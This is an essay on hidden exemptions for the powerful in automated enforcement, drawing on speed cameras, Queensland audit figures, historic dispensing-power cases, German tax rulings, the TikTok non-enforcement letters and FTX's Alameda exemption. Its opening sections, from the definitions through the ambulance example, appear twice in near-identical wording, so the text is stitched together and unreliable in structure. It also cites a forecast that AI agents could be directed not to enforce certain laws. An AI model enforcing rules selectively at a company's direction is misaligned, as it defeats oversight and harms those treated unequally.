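# Hidden exemptions for the powerful in automated enforcement: how they arise, how to find them and how to challenge them

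## What automated enforcement is, and what counts as a hidden exemption

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect breaches of a rule, choose whom to pursue, or impose the penalty. A person may or may not sign off on the result. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Tax authorities also use software to pick the returns they examine, and social media companies use it to take down posts. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney's essay *AI and Microdirectives* (Schneier on Security, 2023) also lists breathalysers and the "copyright bots" that scan the internet for infringing material and send takedown notices with almost no human involvement.

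An exemption is any arrangement under which the enforcer does not apply a rule to someone the rule covers. Most exemptions are open and unremarkable. A hidden exemption appears neither in the published rule nor in anything the operator has disclosed to the people who oversee the system. It can last a long time because the person who benefits has no reason to complain and nobody else receives notice that a fine was not issued.

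Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects the problem to grow. AI agents, meaning programs that pursue goals with little supervision, may in time decide which laws to enforce and against whom, and Kolt warns that the companies that build them could direct them not to enforce certain laws when that suits the business. This is a forecast, and Kolt gives no case of it happening. But a hidden exemption doesn't require advanced AI. It could be a list of number plates that the camera software skips. Programmers call this an allowlist, which is a list of people, accounts or vehicles that a system is set to skip or treat more gently.

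### From the camera to the fine

It helps to think of an enforcement system as six stages, since an exemption can enter at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The operator gathers records of what people do | A roadside camera photographs passing cars |
| Detecting a possible breach | Software picks out records that may show a breach | A program compares the wages on a tax return with the wages the employer reported, and finds a gap |
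| Scoring | Software estimates how likely or how serious the breach is | A program gives a social media post a 92% chance of being a threat |
| Selecting cases | A cut-off or a quota determines which cases go forward | A tax office with staff for 5,000 examinations takes the 5,000 highest scores |
| Human review | A person looks at the case | An officer checks whether the object in a driver's hand is really a phone |
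| Penalty | The enforcer acts | The driver gets a fine in the post |

Real systems merge some of these stages and skip others. A plain speed camera hardly needs scoring, and some systems issue penalties without human review.

Rare figures from the Australian state of Queensland show how many cases survive each step. The state uses cameras and image-recognition AI to catch drivers who hold a phone or travel without a seatbelt. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that in 2024 the AI made 208.4 million assessments of photographs from cameras on 12 fixed lanes and 9 portable devices. One photograph can count twice, once for the phone and once for the seatbelt. The AI passed 2.7 million of these assessments to staff at the private vendor that owns and runs the system. They sent 137,000 on to the state's revenue office, where two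 people look at each case. The office issued 114,000 fines, some of which it later withdrew. About one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine.

So 98.7% of the assessments never reached the vendor's reviewers, presumably rightly in nearly all cases, because the driver was wearing a seatbelt and not using a phone. But reviewers see only what the earlier stages let through, so they can stop a wrongful fine but can't notice when a driver who should have been fined was skipped. Queensland's transport department compares the AI's results with human assessments every week, but a check of that kind could find a skipped car only if the sample includes photographs that the AI discarded.

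The Queensland Audit Office also found that the transport department kept no central record of the AI systems it was using or developing. An outsider looking for exemptions there would first have to find out which systems existed.

### Why a speeding driver might never get a fine

Suppose a driver speeds regularly for a year and no fine arrives. At least four explanations are possible, and they look much the same from the outside.

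Section 87 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* is a published exemption, so anyone can read it and argue about its terms. In Great Britain, it lifts speed limits from vehicles in use for fire, ambulance or police purposes when keeping to the limit "would be likely to hinder" that use. In England and Wales, it also covers National Crime Agency vehicles if the driver has been trained in high-speed driving or is being trained at the time. The exemption depends on what the vehicle is being used for, so an ambulance crew driving to get lunch has to keep to the limit.

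The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023), which lets six cities try out speed cameras, rules out a civil penalty against any authorised emergency vehicle, regardless of what the vehicle was doing at the time.

The difference in wording matters when someone writes the software. A camera can read an ambulance's number plate, but the plate does not show whether the ambulance was on a call. If a British operator set the system to skip every ambulance, it would spare some drivers whom the Act does not exempt. If the operator told nobody, those drivers would have a hidden exemption that grew out of a lawful one. I would not call this sinister, and it may well be common.

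## What automated enforcement is, and what counts as a hidden exemption

Automated enforcement is the use of software to detect breaches of a rule, choose whom to pursue, or impose the penalty, whether or not a person signs off on the result. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Tax authorities use software to pick which returns to examine, and social media companies use it to take down posts. Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney's essay *AI and Microdirectives* (Schneier on Security blog, 2023) also lists breathalysers and the "copyright bots" that scan the internet for infringing material and send takedown notices with almost no human involvement.

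An exemption is any arrangement under which the enforcer does not apply a rule to someone the rule covers. Most exemptions are open and unremarkable. An exemption is hidden if it appears neither in the published rule nor in anything the operator has disclosed to the system's overseers. It can last a long time, because the person who benefits has no reason to complain and nobody else is told when a fine is not issued.

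In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects software to make more enforcement decisions. AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals with little supervision, may in time decide which laws to enforce and against whom. Kolt warns that the companies that build them could direct them to leave certain laws unenforced where that suits the business. This is a forecast, and Kolt gives no case of it happening. But a simple exemption needs no advanced AI, only a list of number plates that the camera software skips. Programmers call this an allowlist, and it can contain any people, accounts or vehicles that a system is instructed to skip or treat more gently.

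### From the camera to the fine

It helps to think of an enforcement system as six stages, since an exemption can enter at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The operator gathers records of what people do | A roadside camera photographs passing cars |
| Detecting a possible breach | Software picks out records that may show a breach | A program compares the wages on a tax return with the wages the employer reported, and finds a gap |
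| Scoring | Software estimates how likely or how serious the breach is | A program gives a social media post a 92% chance of being a threat |
| Selecting cases | A cut-off or a quota determines which cases go forward | A tax office with staff for 5,000 examinations takes the 5,000 highest scores |
| Human review | A person looks at the case | An officer checks whether the object in a driver's hand is really a phone |
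| Penalty | The enforcer acts | The driver gets a fine in the post |

Real systems combine some of these stages and skip others. A simple speed camera hardly needs scoring, and some systems issue penalties without human review.

The Australian state of Queensland uses cameras and image-recognition AI to catch drivers who hold a phone or travel without a seatbelt. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) shows how many cases passed each step in 2024. The AI made 208.4 million assessments of pictures from cameras on 12 fixed lanes and 9 portable devices. (One photograph can count twice, once for the phone and once for the seatbelt.) It passed 2.7 million of these to staff at the private vendor that owns and runs the system. The vendor's staff sent 137,000 on to the state's revenue office, where two people look at each case. The state issued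 114,000 fines and later withdrew some of them. Roughly one assessment in 1,800 ended in a fine.

So 98.7% of the assessments never reached the vendor's reviewers. In nearly all of these cases, the driver was presumably wearing a seatbelt and not using a phone. Because reviewers see only what the earlier stages let through, they can stop a wrongful fine but can't notice when the system skips a driver who should have been fined. Queensland's transport department compares the AI's results with human assessments every week. That check could find a skipped car only if its sample includes photographs that the AI discarded.

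The Queensland Audit Office also found that the transport department kept no central record of the AI systems it was using or developing. An outsider looking for exemptions there would first have to find out which systems existed.

### Why a speeding driver might never get a fine

Suppose a driver speeds regularly for a year and receives no fine. At least four explanations are possible, and an outsider would have trouble telling them apart.

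In Great Britain, section 87 of the *Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984* exempts vehicles being used for fire, ambulance or police purposes from speed limits whenever keeping to the limit "would be likely to hinder" that use. In England and Wales, it also covers National Crime Agency vehicles if the driver has been trained in high-speed driving or is being trained. This exemption is published, so anyone can read it and dispute its terms. It depends on what the vehicle is being used for, so an ambulance crew driving to get lunch has to keep to the limit.

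The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 645* (2023), which lets six cities try out speed cameras, has a broader exemption. It bars civil penalties against any authorised emergency vehicle, whatever the vehicle was doing at the time.

The difference in wording matters when somebody writes the software, because a camera can read an ambulance's number plate, but the plate does not show whether the ambulance was on a call. A British operator who set the system to skip every ambulance would spare some drivers whom the Act does not exempt. If the operator told nobody, those drivers would have a hidden exemption that grew out of a lawful one, quite possibly without any bad intent.

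Or the car may be on a list that no outsider knows about. Police forces run unmarked cars, and publishing their plates would defeat the purpose. If the operator shows the list to an inspector or a court with the power to object, the exemption is confidential but not hidden. A hidden exemption may still be lawful, since the legal tests are a separate matter. Secret lists usually make people angry because they amount to selective enforcement, in which the operator enforces the rule against only some of those who break it, for reasons that the rule does not recognise.

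A third possibility is that the driver has never passed a camera. The California Legislature capped the number of cameras at 125 for a city of more than 3 million people and at 9 for a city of fewer than 300,000, and it kept them off state routes, including every freeway. Someone who speeds only on the freeway will never get a fine from this programme. This is structural neglect, meaning under-enforcement against a group that results from budgets, data or targets rather than from a decision to spare anyone. The legislature evidently saw the risk, because it also required cities to spread the cameras over "geographically and socioeconomically diverse" places and to explain in a public report how they did so.

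Structural neglect can favour the well-off as much as any secret list, and the people it disadvantages may not care about the distinction. But the remedies differ, because more cameras or a different target will fix neglect and have no effect on a list. The distinction may also become sharper with time. Kolt attributes today's patchy enforcement to the limited capacity of human organisations and expects AI agents to lift that limit. If they do, understaffing will explain fewer of the gaps.

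Finally, the system may have made a mistake, for example because there was mud on the plate or the software read a B as an 8. Errors can also penalise drivers wrongly. National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) describes one such error on roads in England where the speed limit changes with the traffic. A slight delay between some cameras and the signs meant that the cameras at times caught drivers for breaking a limit that had already changed. National Highways counted about 2,650 erroneous activations since 2021, fewer than two a day. Some drivers wrongly faced enforcement action and had good reason to protest, whereas a fault that let speeding drivers off would give nobody the same reason to report it.

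Unlike an exemption, an ordinary error is something nobody wants, and the operator corrects it once it comes to light. Whether a flaw counts as an error or an exemption therefore depends on what people know. Suppose a fault causes the cameras to miss one expensive make of car. It starts as an error, but if an engineer reports it and a manager sees who benefits and decides to leave it alone, it becomes an exemption, even though the code hasn't changed. Structural neglect can also become an exemption, when an official who could move a camera keeps it away from a particular street as a favour. An examiner therefore needs to find out who knew what, and when, as well as what the software does.

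### The written rule and the rule the machine applies

A difference between the software and the written rule does not by itself show an exemption either, because some difference is close to unavoidable. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studies the seven years that Major League Baseball spent automating the judgement of whether a pitch passes through the strike zone. The rulebook defines the zone as a box over home plate whose top and bottom depend on the batter's stance. The machine uses a flat plane at the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. The two differ because the league could not measure stances reliably enough, it wanted more action in the game, and umpires warned that nobody would accept some of the strikes that a literal reading of the rulebook produces.

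The league made those choices knowingly, but none of them was a favour to a particular player. Speed cameras have a similar history. As Wang and colleagues note, many trigger a fine only at several miles per hour above the posted limit, partly to allow for measurement error and partly because police officers do not usually ticket anyone for going one mile per hour over. California wrote its margin into the statute, so its cameras photograph only cars travelling at least 11 miles per hour over the limit. An operator who set such a margin without disclosing it would, strictly speaking, have created a hidden exemption, though a mild one, since every driver would get it. A margin of 10 miles per hour for most plates and 40 for a few would be more serious.

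Programmers can also create large differences in enforcement without noticing that they have made a choice. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, describes an experiment in which programmers wrote code to enforce speed limits, using numerical data for both the car's speed and the limit. For the same commute, some programs issued no tickets, while one issued a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had no legal training and had to settle questions the law left open, such as whether a driver who stays above the limit for a whole minute commits one offence or sixty.

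Wang and colleagues conclude from the baseball case that the enforcement technology is in effect the rule, and that researchers should ask how people experience it instead of measuring how far it departs from the text. That may suit baseball, but if the rule for fines and taxes is whatever the machine does, then a machine that skips the mayor's car has broken no rule. The written text has to remain the standard, though some departures from it are innocent. A departure is suspicious when it depends on who the person is and the rule gives no reason why that should matter.

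### A city that skips 500 cars

A hypothetical city has speed cameras and 1,000,000 registered cars, each of which normally has a 10% chance of being fined in any given year. The software secretly exempts 500 cars belonging to councillors, senior officials and a few well-connected firms. The cameras photograph these cars like any others, but their owners never receive a fine. The published rules do not mention the exemption, and the council committee that oversees the cameras does not know about it.

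The equal 10% is a simplification, since real drivers differ widely in how far and how fast they drive, but it shows how hard the skipped cars are to detect. They make up one car in 2,000, and their missing fines, about 50 a year, would be too few to notice among the normal changes in a yearly total near 100,000. A year without a fine doesn't show that a particular car is exempt, because nine in ten ordinary cars aren't fined that year either.

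The evidence may not last long either. California's law requires cities to destroy, within five business days, any photograph that does not lead to a notice. This protects the privacy of drivers who did nothing wrong. If the invented city did the same, it would also destroy the photographs of speeding cars that the system skipped.

Anyone who suspects that the city keeps such a list has to establish separately whether it exists, whether it is lawful, and what can be done about it. The 500 plates might turn out to belong to undercover police and be exempt under a statute that the committee had overlooked. Or the list might be plainly unlawful, but no resident might have the right to challenge it in court.

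## Which exemptions the law allows and which it forbids

Even with proof that the invented city spares 500 cars, a court would still have to decide whether the city had broken the law, because enforcers let people off every day and much of that is legal. Under English and American constitutional law, the executive cannot excuse people from a statute on its own authority. Officials bound by equality clauses also cannot punish one group for what they tolerate in another. Germany's Constitutional Court has even voided a tax because people who evaded it ran almost no risk of being caught.

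### A licence for one man

The oldest of these disputes is about the dispensing power, a ruler's claimed power to excuse a named person from obeying a statute. King James II of England used it for Sir Edward Hales, a Catholic he had made an army officer. A 1673 statute required officers to take certain oaths and sign a declaration against Catholic doctrine within about three months. Anyone who sued an officer for failing to do so could win £500. Hales took no oaths, but before his time ran out, the king gave him letters patent, a formal royal document that let him hold his post as though the statute did not exist.

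Hales's coachman, Godden, sued him in 1686, and the two had almost certainly arranged the suit to get a ruling. *The Case of Sir Edward Hales, Baronet* (1689), a printed report of the trial, gives both arguments. Godden's lawyer accepted that the king could dispense with some penal laws, but argued that he could not dispense with one in which every subject had an interest, or use a dispensation to restore a capacity that a statute had taken away. The king's lawyer replied that murder is wrong in itself, whereas serving without taking the oaths was wrong only because Parliament had forbidden it. He added that the king needed to be free of laws about government, because in an emergency a law meant to preserve the state might destroy it.

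The chief justice, Sir Edward Herbert, found the case easy. He reasoned that God had dispensed with his own law when he told Abraham to sacrifice Isaac, and that a human lawgiver could do the same, since even the wisest cannot foresee every case. Eleven of the twelve judges sided with Hales. They held that the laws of England were the king's laws, that he could dispense with penal laws when necessity required it, and that he was the "sole Judge" of that necessity.

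Herbert's point about foresight is good, and modern arguments for discretion repeat it in some form. The problem is the last holding, which let the man who granted the exemption decide alone whether anyone needed it.

The judgment made Herbert so unpopular that he published a defence of it, *A Short Account of the Authorities in Law* (1688). He explained that a dispensation is given to a particular person by name and makes an act lawful for that person, though the act "continues unlawful" for everybody else. A pardon forgives an act that was unlawful when the person did it. Herbert declined to defend the king's recent declaration setting aside all the laws on religion at once. That was a suspension, and he said it would have to be judged separately.

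Herbert's main precedent is awkward because, if he read it correctly, the courts had let the king make exemptions that Parliament had expressly forbidden. A statute of Henry VI's reign barred sheriffs from serving for more than a year and voided any royal grant to the contrary, even one that expressly overrode the statute. According to Herbert, the judges under Henry VII upheld such a grant anyway.

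An entry on a camera's allowlist works much like Hales's letters patent, exempting a person chosen in advance from a rule that still applies to everyone else. But a driver on a secret list never has to produce proof of the exemption, whereas Hales had to produce his letters in open court.

### From the Bill of Rights to the Postmaster General

James lost his throne in 1688, and Parliament replied to the judges the following year in the *Bill of Rights* (1689). It declared any suspension of laws without its consent illegal, but condemned dispensing with laws only "as it hath beene assumed and exercised of late", presumably because some members did not want to upset older grants. For the future, section II makes a dispensation from a statute void unless the statute itself allows it.

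British law still works this way. Ambulances may break the speed limit on a call because Parliament wrote that exemption into the Road Traffic Regulation Act. A minister who thinks it too narrow has to ask Parliament to widen it.

Two centuries later, the jurist A. V. Dicey turned the principle into a general account of the rule of law in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), arguing that rank puts nobody outside the ordinary law. In the passage quoted in the New World Encyclopedia's *A.V. Dicey*, he held that officials of every rank, whether they run the government or collect its taxes, must answer for unlawful acts just as a private citizen would. On this view, a speeding mayor is as liable as a speeding plumber. The passage is less help against an officer who notices the mayor speeding and does nothing, because it addresses officials' acts rather than their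 omissions.

Dicey's ideal still has defenders in debates about technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) opposes most new laws written for AI, partly because they endanger the long-valued principle that rules bind everyone, "politically favored or not".

In the United States, the Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Amos Kendall, the Postmaster General, tried to treat that duty as a power. He struck out payments that his predecessor had credited to a group of mail contractors. Congress then passed an act in 1836 that required a Treasury lawyer to settle the contractors' claims and Kendall to credit whatever sum the lawyer found due. The lawyer found $161,563.89 due, but Kendall credited $122,101.46 and refused the remaining $39,462.43.

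In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), lawyers for Postmaster General Amos Kendall argued that he answered only to the president, who is charged with executing the laws. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would give the president "a dispensing power" that no part of the Constitution supported. The Court said a duty to see that laws are executed could not imply "a power to forbid their execution".

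In *Kendall*, Congress had left the Postmaster General nothing to decide, so crediting the money was a ministerial act, meaning a plain duty that involves no judgement. Choosing which speeding drivers to pursue usually does involve judgement. The case is therefore most useful against an operator whose statute requires a penalty for every recorded breach, and much weaker where the statute only permits one.

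### The laundries of San Francisco

Equality law addresses an exemption through the people whom the enforcer did punish. In 1880 San Francisco made it a crime to run a laundry without the board of supervisors' consent, unless the building was brick or stone. Chinese residents ran about 240 of the city's roughly 320 laundries. About 310 of the 320 were in wooden buildings, like nine-tenths of the city's houses, so nearly every laundry needed the board's consent.

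Yick Wo had run his laundry in the same building for 22 years. The fire wardens had inspected it and found it safe, and the health officer had approved the drains. The board refused him consent in 1885, and he was later jailed for not paying a $10 fine.

The facts in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) were unusually clear. The board had turned down Yick Wo and 200 other Chinese applicants, but had granted the petition of every non-Chinese applicant except Mrs Mary Meagles. The city had arrested more than 150 Chinese laundrymen and left alone eighty-odd other laundries, also in wooden buildings. The sheriff admitted all this, adding only that the other laundries had no scaffolding on their roofs.

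Lawyers would now call the owners of those eighty laundries comparators, meaning people in the same position as the complainant except for the feature being tested. The scaffolding argument was meant to show that the two groups were in different positions, but the Court treated their conditions as similar.

The judges objected to the ordinance because it gave the board "a naked and arbitrary power" with no standard to follow. They also held that even a fairly worded law violates the Constitution if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". They could find no reason for the pattern except hostility to the applicants' race and nationality. They quoted a Maryland court that had struck down a Baltimore ordinance letting the mayor order any steam engine removed, and had warned that favouritism and similar motives are "easy of concealment and difficult to be detected".

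The owners of the 500 cars in the invented city are linked by influence rather than race. American courts are generally much more tolerant of distinctions that do not involve race and often accept any rational reason for them, but it is hard to think of a rational link between sitting on a council and being safe at high speed. The remedy is a bigger difficulty. The Court freed Yick Wo and another laundryman, Wo Lee, but did not order the city to pursue the other eighty laundries. A fined driver who won on the same ground might get the fine cancelled but leave the list unchanged.

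### A tax that only the honest paid

In its ruling of 27 June 1991 on the tax on savings interest, the German Constitutional Court dealt with an exemption that nobody had granted to anyone by name. Savers had to declare their interest, but tax inspectors examining a bank's own books were not free to record what they saw in its customers' accounts and pass it on. That restriction began as an administrative decree in 1979, and the legislature later put it into the Tax Code as section 30a.

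The court held that a tax statute must burden people equally in fact as well as on paper. If the legislature designs a collection procedure that is bound to burden people unequally, the tax itself can become unconstitutional. The legislature therefore has to back up taxpayers' declarations with real checks or have the tax deducted at source. The court left the tax in force for the time being and gave the legislature until the start of 1993 to fix it.

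Section 30a was still in force when a retired professor of tax law brought the next important case. He had declared 1,752 Deutschmarks of profit on shares sold within six months of purchase. Such profits were taxable in 1997, but he argued that the state could not tax him because people who did not declare them paid nothing.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Speculative transactions tax case* (2004) first held that the legislature was entitled to tax profits of this kind. The judges then asked whether someone who left the profit off a return ran a real risk of discovery in the "standard case", meaning an ordinary return that a tax office handles in bulk rather than the rare one that gets special attention. Private investors had no duty to keep records of their trades or attach bank statements, banks had no duty to report the trades, and section 30a blocked access to most of the accounts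 that would have revealed them.

Enforcement was also weak in practice. The Bundesrechnungshof, Germany's federal audit office, investigated this in 2002 because the number of private investors had risen sharply since the mid-1990s. It studied about 400 cases, many involving people with incomes in the millions, and found that tax offices had generally accepted whatever the return stated. At the hearing, a tax official described trying to write between 40 and 60 notes on investors at two banks, which refused to hand over the addresses.

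No one could tell the judges how much tax had gone uncollected. A union of tax officials estimated €1.5 billion a year, while the German Stock Institute, on assumptions it called generous, estimated €140 million to €150 million. The court decided it did not need a figure because the procedural rules and the reports from tax offices were sufficient evidence. Hey (2004), in a commentary on the ruling, noted that even a finding of zero revenue would not have settled the matter, since in theory every investor might have waited until the six months were over to sell. Anyone who tries to prove a hidden exemption solely from an absence of fines faces the same difficulty.

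The government also argued that enforcement is never perfect. The court agreed that ordinary failures do not make a tax unconstitutional. But here the law contradicted itself, because the legislature had imposed a tax while keeping a procedural rule that stopped officials from checking who owed it. The court declared the tax on short-term profits from securities void for 1997 and 1998.

A taxpayer with 70,276 Deutschmarks of gains in 1999 made the same argument to the Federal Constitutional Court in *2 BvR 294/06* (2008) and lost. The court repeated in *2 BvR 2392/07* that it saw no such structural defect from 1999 onwards.

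This doctrine is the closest any of these traditions comes to a remedy for structural neglect, but it applies only where the legislature is responsible, so a shortage of inspectors would not normally be enough. It is not needed against an official who secretly adds a friend to an allowlist, because that official is already breaking the statute. It would fit a law that fined all speeding drivers and then prohibited the camera operator from looking up the owners of company cars. Even there the remedy is crude, because it removes the law for everyone. The German evaders kept their money and honest investors no longer owed the tax. That may be tolerable for a tax on share profits, but few people would want a court to abolish a speed limit because company cars had been escaping it.

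### Why enforcers need some discretion

None of these rulings requires an enforcer to pursue every breach, and there are good reasons not to. Legislatures create far more offences than they pay anyone to pursue. A tax office with staff for 5,000 examinations cannot examine every return, and it would catch more evasion by looking for the worst cases than by picking at random. Software makes breaches easier to detect, but staff time still limits how many can be pursued. Queensland's revenue office, for example, still has two people look at each case.

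Discretion also allows mercy. A father who speeds to hospital with a bleeding child has broken the rule, but most people would think badly of an officer who fined him. No legislature can list all such cases in advance. In the experiment with programmers, the program that ticketed every sensor reading above the speed limit shows what happens when a rule is enforced literally and nobody is in a position to object that the result is absurd.

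Some laws are also bad. New York treated adultery as a crime from 1907 until 2024 but hardly ever prosecuted anyone, and full enforcement would have been far worse. It might have led to an earlier repeal, since legislators would have felt the law's effects themselves, but only after harming the people prosecuted in the meantime.

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, accepted most of this in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He thought government by rules alone was impossible and would be unjust even if it were possible, but he warned that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate". He wanted to remove discretion that served no purpose and make the rest visible to the public. He argued that officials should publish their enforcement policies, give reasons, follow their own precedents and let someone else check their decisions. In *Police Discretion* (1975),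 a study of Chicago, he criticised the police for pretending to enforce every law while officers on the street decided which ones to ignore.

Zachary Price, a constitutional scholar, argues in *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty* (2014) that a president may decline to enforce a law in a particular case and may prioritise some offences when resources are scarce. In his view, however, a president may not promise people in advance that they can break the law without authority from Congress, because that would revive the dispensing power. A president without that authority also may not stop enforcing a law against a whole category of offenders because he disagrees with it, since that would revive the suspending power.

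Davis wanted the police to tell the public which offences they would overlook, but on Price's view such an announcement can become a licence, because people will rely on it. A human police force can reduce this conflict by treating small offences as a low priority and still ticketing a few of them. Software can't do this so easily, since a camera set to ignore speeds less than 11 miles per hour over the limit ignores them every time. California avoided the problem by putting the margin in the statute, which makes it both public and authorised.

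Davis and Price would both condemn the city's list of 500 cars, because no policy explains it and the city chose the beneficiaries before they had done anything. Since it chose them in advance, the city also could not call the list mercy, which depends on the circumstances of an offence.

### The TikTok letters

Price's line faced a hard test in the United States in 2025. A law Congress passed in 2024 required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to give up control of the app's American business by 19 January 2025. App stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok running after that date faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, which could in theory total $850 billion for its about 170 million American users. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January.

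Three days later President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he then extended the pause several times. The law allowed only one delay, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, which Trump did not do.

The department also wrote to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and several other companies, assuring them that they could continue to serve TikTok without incurring liability. In some of the letters, it added that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period in question. The president's order was public from the start, but the letters came out only in July 2025, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act.

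Attorney General Pam Bondi argued that the president had found that a sudden shutdown would interfere with his national security and foreign affairs duties, and that the law should not be read to intrude on those core powers. The letters can also be defended on the grounds that the pause was meant to allow time for a sale. Companies in the same position got much the same assurance, so the department was not obviously favouring Google over Apple. Prosecutors also agree not to prosecute companies fairly often.

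But those agreements normally cover things a company has already done, and the company usually has to give something in return. The TikTok letters covered conduct that had not yet happened. They went to named companies and left the statute in force, so they look much like the document that James II gave Hales. They also went beyond setting priorities, because they were meant to remove the companies' worry that a later administration might sue, which it would ordinarily have five years to do. A department that simply had other priorities could have stayed silent and left that worry in place.

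The national security argument is weaker because Congress addressed the same subject and set the terms for a delay. *Kendall* also counts against the letters, but it does not decide the matter, because bringing a lawsuit involves more judgement than crediting a fixed sum. Under Price's test, the letters are forbidden. Finding someone with standing, the legal right to bring the complaint before a court, is a separate problem.

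### Four questions to ask about any exemption

These traditions come from different countries and would not always lead to the same result, but an examiner can draw four questions from them. Does the exemption have a legal basis? Has the operator published it? Does the reason for it fit the purpose of the rule? Can someone other than the person who granted the exemption review it? The table applies these questions to three cars that a British speed camera might skip.

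| | Ambulance on a call | Undercover police car following a suspect | Legislator's car on the way to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Yes, if the speed limit would hinder the journey | Yes, on the same condition | None |
| Published | Yes | The rule is public, the number plate is not | No |
| Reason fits the rule | Yes: speed limits protect lives, and so does reaching a patient | Usually: losing the suspect may be worse than the added danger | No: holding office does not make speeding safer |
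| Review | Easy, by comparing the time with the dispatch log | Possible, if an inspector can see the list and the duty records | None, if the list is hidden |

The ambulance's "yes" in each row applies only while it is on a call. To respect that condition, an operator can let the camera record every ambulance and then cancel the fines that match an emergency in the dispatch log. This is more work than setting the camera to ignore ambulance plates, but it leaves a record of each exemption and the reason for it.

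The police have to keep an undercover car's plate secret, but they have no similar reason to hide that an exemption list exists, who may add to it, or how many cars are on it. The inspector should check that every plate on the list belongs to a police vehicle, because someone could use a confidential list to exempt a friend's car.

A legislator might cite the privilege from arrest that some constitutions give to members travelling to a session. The US Constitution has such a clause, with exceptions, but being sent a fine by post is not an arrest.

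The legislature could pass a statute exempting its own members' cars. The exemption would then be public and have a legal basis, but the reason for it would fit the rule no better than before. A British court would still have to apply it, because British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. In Germany or the United States, a fined driver could argue that it violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. An exemption made for a poor reason can therefore be lawful, but an official who grants one without any legal basis has usually broken the law, even if the reason is good.

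## Where an exemption can be hidden, and whether automation makes hiding easier

Someone who wanted to exempt the invented city's 500 cars could do it at any of the six stages between the camera and the fine. The stage they choose affects what an examiner can find afterwards.

| Stage | What the exemption looks like | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | The camera or its database drops the records of certain cars | A gap: the camera counted 41,200 cars but the database holds 41,180 |
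| Detecting a possible breach | The software finds the car on an allowlist, or finds a flag on the owner's account, and skips it | The list or flag, the code that reads it, and perhaps a photograph of a speeding car with no breach recorded |
| Scoring | The software applies a more generous threshold to some cars | A recorded speed that would have brought anyone else a fine |
| Selecting cases | Managers set a target that staff can meet without ever reaching certain people | The target, and years of figures in which those people hardly appear |
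| Human review | The case goes to a reviewer or a queue that never finishes it | A case still open after the deadline for issuing a fine |
| Penalty | An official cancels the fine | The fine, the cancellation and usually the official's login |

An exemption generally leaves more evidence the later it is made in the enforcement process. If an official cancels the 500 cars' fines one by one, an examiner can sort the city's cancellations by number plate and by login, and the pattern should stand out. If the camera drops the records at the roadside, the examiner has only a count that doesn't add up, and cameras also lose some records through ordinary faults. A second source can help, such as a car park barrier log that records a councillor's car a minute after the camera should have photographed it.

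People who do favours can use only the access they have, so they don't always pick the stage where a favour is best hidden. A clerk in the fines office can cancel a fine but can't edit the camera software, and the reverse may be true of an engineer at the vendor. An examiner would do well to find out who can change what at each stage before looking for any particular exemption.

Allowlists and account flags are the easiest exemptions to prove once an examiner has access to the system, because they identify the beneficiary. However, many of the entries may be lawful.

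A target for selecting cases can spare a group without naming it. Suppose a tax office has 20,000 staff hours a year, and a simple return takes 4 hours to examine while a complicated company return takes 200. The office can examine 5,000 simple returns a year, and each company return it examines means 50 fewer simple ones. If head office judges managers by the number of examinations, they have a reason to avoid company returns, even if nobody decided to spare the companies. This is structural neglect, unless someone keeps the target because of who benefits. Evidence of that motive would be in memos and minutes, since the code would show nothing wrong.

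Slow review may also hide an exemption or have an innocent cause, because queues grow whenever staff leave. An examiner can at least compare waiting times, and should scrutinise any separate queue for important people, such as the one in Meta's cross-check programme for posts by prominent users.

### FTX's rule for everyone but Alameda

The best-documented hidden exemption in software comes from a private company, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose customers traded $10 billion to $15 billion a day by 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX and owned 90% of Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded on it. Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, owned the other 10%. The rule Alameda was exempt from was FTX's own and not a law, but software enforced it automatically against every other customer.

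The rule concerned borrowing. Suppose a customer puts up $1,000, borrows $4,000 from other customers and buys $5,000 of Bitcoin. If the price falls by 20%, the Bitcoin is worth what she owes, and any further fall can cost the lenders money. FTX therefore required borrowers to keep a minimum amount of collateral (assets that secure a loan). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued Wang and Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda from 2021. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), FTX told another regulator that its software checked each customer's position every 30 seconds. If the collateral fell short, the software sold the customer's assets until the shortfall was gone, a process traders call automatic liquidation.

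That other regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, also sued, and its *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) describes what the code did for Alameda. A setting labelled "allow negative" let Alameda make transactions it didn't have the assets to pay for. Axios' *FTX co-founder Gary Wang says SBF steered privileges given to Alameda* reports an example Wang gave the jury at Bankman-Fried's trial. With $10 in its account, Alameda could withdraw $100 and carry a negative balance, which no other customer could do.

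FTX introduced the setting in the summer of 2019, within months of opening. Around May 2020, its engineers exempted Alameda from automatic liquidation. The CFTC alleged that they hard-coded this exemption, so FTX's software could not liquidate Alameda under any conditions. The privileges also sped up Alameda's orders, because the software did not have to check whether Alameda could pay.

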